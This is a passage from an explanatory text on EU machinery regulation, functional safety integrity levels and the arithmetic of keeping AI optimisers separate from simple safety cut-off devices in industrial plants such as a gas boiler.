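The Omnibus changed the AI Act's structure most for machinery, which in EU law includes industrial robots, presses and packaging machines. It moved the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, to the part of the Act's annex for products governed mainly by their own laws. The Act still determines which AI in a machine is high-risk, but most of its duties, including Article 14, no longer apply directly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

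The list of rules to carry over includes the section that contains Article 14, and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It does not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. Because the Machinery Regulation is mainly about what manufacturers build, that requirement will not apply to a factory that uses high-risk AI only in its machines. Workplace safety law also requires employers to train staff, but the best reply to the fear that oversight will be nominal is weaker in such a factory.

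The Machinery Regulation already contains rules that matter for AI, which start to apply in January 2027, well before the additions. The first covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot when someone approaches. The manufacturer must involve an outside assessment body to certify such a component. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in, but only for that system. It is arguable whether the wording covers a model that stops learning before it is sold.

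A second set of rules covers control systems that evolve and can operate with varying autonomy. These systems must not make the machine go beyond its defined task and movement space, a rule that resembles the fixed limits around Google's cooling AI. The machine must be able to record data about its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.

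For autonomous mobile machines, such as a driverless truck that carries drums around a chemical works, the Regulation in effect requires human-on-the-loop supervision. The truck must work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people and obstacles, or both. It must have a supervisory function that lets a person see remotely what it is doing and warns them of danger. That person may start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the truck must not operate while the supervisory function is off. The supervisor does not have to approve each turn, and cannot use the function for ordinary driving, which limits the damage that a tired supervisor or an intruder could do with it.

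*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation yet. Until there are, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act, once those exist.

### Safety integrity levels

None of these laws specifies how unlikely a dangerous failure must be. Engineers use functional safety standards to turn a tolerable risk into a requirement for equipment. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, each level is a range of allowed probabilities that the function will fail on demand, meaning when it must act to prevent an accident.

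| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Time between accidents if demands come once in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

In the boiler, suppose a dangerous mixture of gas and air occurs once in 10 years, and the owner can tolerate an explosion once in 50,000 years. The device that cuts off the gas may then fail with a probability of at most

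(1/50,000) / (1/10) = 0.0002 per demand,

which is in the band for level 3. The level alone is not precise enough, however. A device with a failure probability of 0.0009 is also in that band, but would allow an explosion about once in 11,000 years.

The owner could also add another layer of protection. If an operator with an independent gauge has time to respond and fails one time in ten, only one demand in 100 years reaches the cut-off device. The device's permitted probability of failure is then 0.002, which is level 2. This works only if the operator and the device do not depend on the same sensor.

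Testing alone can hardly prove a figure of 0.0002. If a device really fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than 0.0002, that chance must be at most 5% when *p* is 0.0002:

(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 14,978.

The device would therefore need about 15,000 demands without a failure. At one real demand every 10 years, this would take 150,000 years. Engineers could create an artificial demand every ten minutes and finish in about 104 days, but the test would cover only the kinds of fault they had thought to create. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 24,000 demands.

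### Why conventional devices are easier to trust

Engineers can claim such low figures for simple equipment because they do not rely on testing the complete function thousands of times. They know from many plants how often a type of valve or switch fails, and they inspect each one at regular intervals. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ and the owner tests the device at intervals of *T*, its average probability of failure is roughly

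λT / 2.

Suppose the cut-off device develops a hidden failure once in 100 years, and the owner tests it yearly. The probability that it fails when needed is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is level 2 and misses the target of 0.0002. The owner installs a second device, so that either can cut off the gas. If their failures were independent, the probability would fall to about 0.00003. But if 5% of failures affect both devices, for example because the same dirt blocks both valves, these shared failures alone contribute 0.00025, and the pair still misses the target. Testing every six months would bring the total down to about 0.00013. Most of the remaining risk comes from shared failures, which is why the standards emphasize independence so strongly.

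This calculation does not work for a neural network. A valve can fail at any time, and engineers can estimate the probability from other valves. A trained network given the same readings normally makes the same mistake every time, so there is no failure rate to look up. Its errors depend on how often the plant enters conditions that the training data represented poorly, and those are the conditions the owner knows least about.

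Ordinary software has faults of this repeatable kind too. IEC 61508 deals with them by having engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the code and review the result, with stricter methods at higher levels. But nobody writes a network's numerical weights from a list of requirements, so a reviewer cannot check them line by line. The 2010 edition of the standard mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against it for levels 2 to 4. The nuclear regulators acknowledge that they still know of no method to quantify an AI component's failure probability.

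### A limited optimiser with a separate cut-off

Owners usually avoid the problem by keeping the AI out of the safety function. The optimiser controls the mixture during normal operation, while a simple device with its own sensor and valve cuts off the gas at a fixed limit. Aramco followed the same principle when it kept the interlocks at Fadhili.

Keeping the cut-off device separate from the AI optimiser greatly reduces what the owner has to prove about the optimiser. Without the device, the optimiser would have to cause a dangerous mixture less than once in 50,000 years. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 years of operation without such an event. With a cut-off device that meets the 0.0002 target, the optimiser may cause a dangerous mixture once in 10 years. Ten similar boilers running for three years without a dangerous mixture would provide 30 boiler-years of evidence,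 enough to support that claim. The owner can then let the optimiser adjust the mixture all day without approval, because the protection does not depend on the optimiser's decisions.

The owner still has to consider how often the AI makes mistakes. If the optimiser caused a dangerous mixture every year, the same cut-off device would allow an explosion once in 5,000 years, ten times the tolerable frequency. Meeting the original target would require a device with a failure probability of 0.00002, which is level 4, and IEC 61511 advises process plants to avoid needing that level where they can. A better solution is to put fixed limits on the mixture in the boiler's ordinary controller, so that the cut-off device is needed less often.

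IEC 61511 also bars owners from assuming that a control system fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years, unless the system itself meets the standard. The same limit applies to an AI optimiser that is part of the normal controls, however well it has performed so far. The boiler's figure of once in 10 years is therefore close to the best that its owner could claim.

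A separate safety function works only where a simple sensor can recognise the danger and the plant has a safe state. The boiler has both, since a boiler without gas cannot explode from unburnt gas. The waterworks is harder to make safe, because too little chlorine is dangerous, but shutting off the supply for long also harms the town, for instance by leaving firefighters without water. In such a case, safety depends more on the AI's limits and the fallback dose, so the owner has less reason to give the AI wide authority.

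### AI inside the safety function

Sometimes a simple sensor is not enough. A light barrier can stop a robot when anything crosses a line, but it cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so it stops the robot far too often in a busy warehouse. A camera with a trained model may be the only practical way to make that distinction. A cautious design would use the camera to slow the robot when a person is several metres away and a conventional sensor to stop it at close range.

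Sharma and Pursiainen point out that ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report from the international standards bodies, covers non-AI safety functions for equipment controlled by AI. The report also covers the use of AI inside safety functions and in developing them, but it sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

The report grades AI in two ways, first by its role. The most demanding grade is for AI that makes decisions within the safety function. Next comes AI that helps to develop the function but does not run in it, then AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, and last AI that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect on it. The boiler optimiser belongs in the third group if its mistakes create more demands on the cut-off device, and moves towards the last group as fixed limits prevent those extra demands. This grading matches the arithmetic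 above better than the scales of autonomy do, because an optimiser can have full authority over the mixture and still have little influence on safety.

The second way to classify AI is by how well engineers can verify the technology. Class I is AI that existing functional safety standards can handle, such as a very small model whose every output engineers can check. For Class II, the standards are not enough, but other known methods can fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. A large language model that decided when to cut off the gas would presumably be in Class III, which is a technical reason for the security agencies' advice against using such models for safety decisions.

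ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 covers controllability, meaning whether a person or another system can take control of an AI system when necessary. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it emphasises whether others can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how to verify all this. It also treats the transfer of control as a process that takes time and effort. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the AI but does not address this process.

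In the boiler, the optimiser might detect unfamiliar gas and signal the operator to take over. If the operator needs 90 seconds to understand the situation, something has to control the air valve until then. Having the ordinary controller hold a mixture with extra air wastes some gas but is safe, so it is clearly better than leaving the optimiser in control when its predictions can no longer be relied on. An owner can test this fallback by triggering the handover at full load, at low load and during a change between the two, and recording how far the mixture drifts each time.

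TR 5469 and TS 8200 are both early steps. ISO normally reviews a technical specification after three years, so TS 8200 would be reviewed in 2027. By 2025, ISO and IEC were drafting a successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements would be an advance because an assessor could check a product against them. Until assessors have agreed requirements for AI inside a safety function, a supplier has to argue each case on its own evidence, while the supplier of a conventional cut-off device can rely on decades of failure records.
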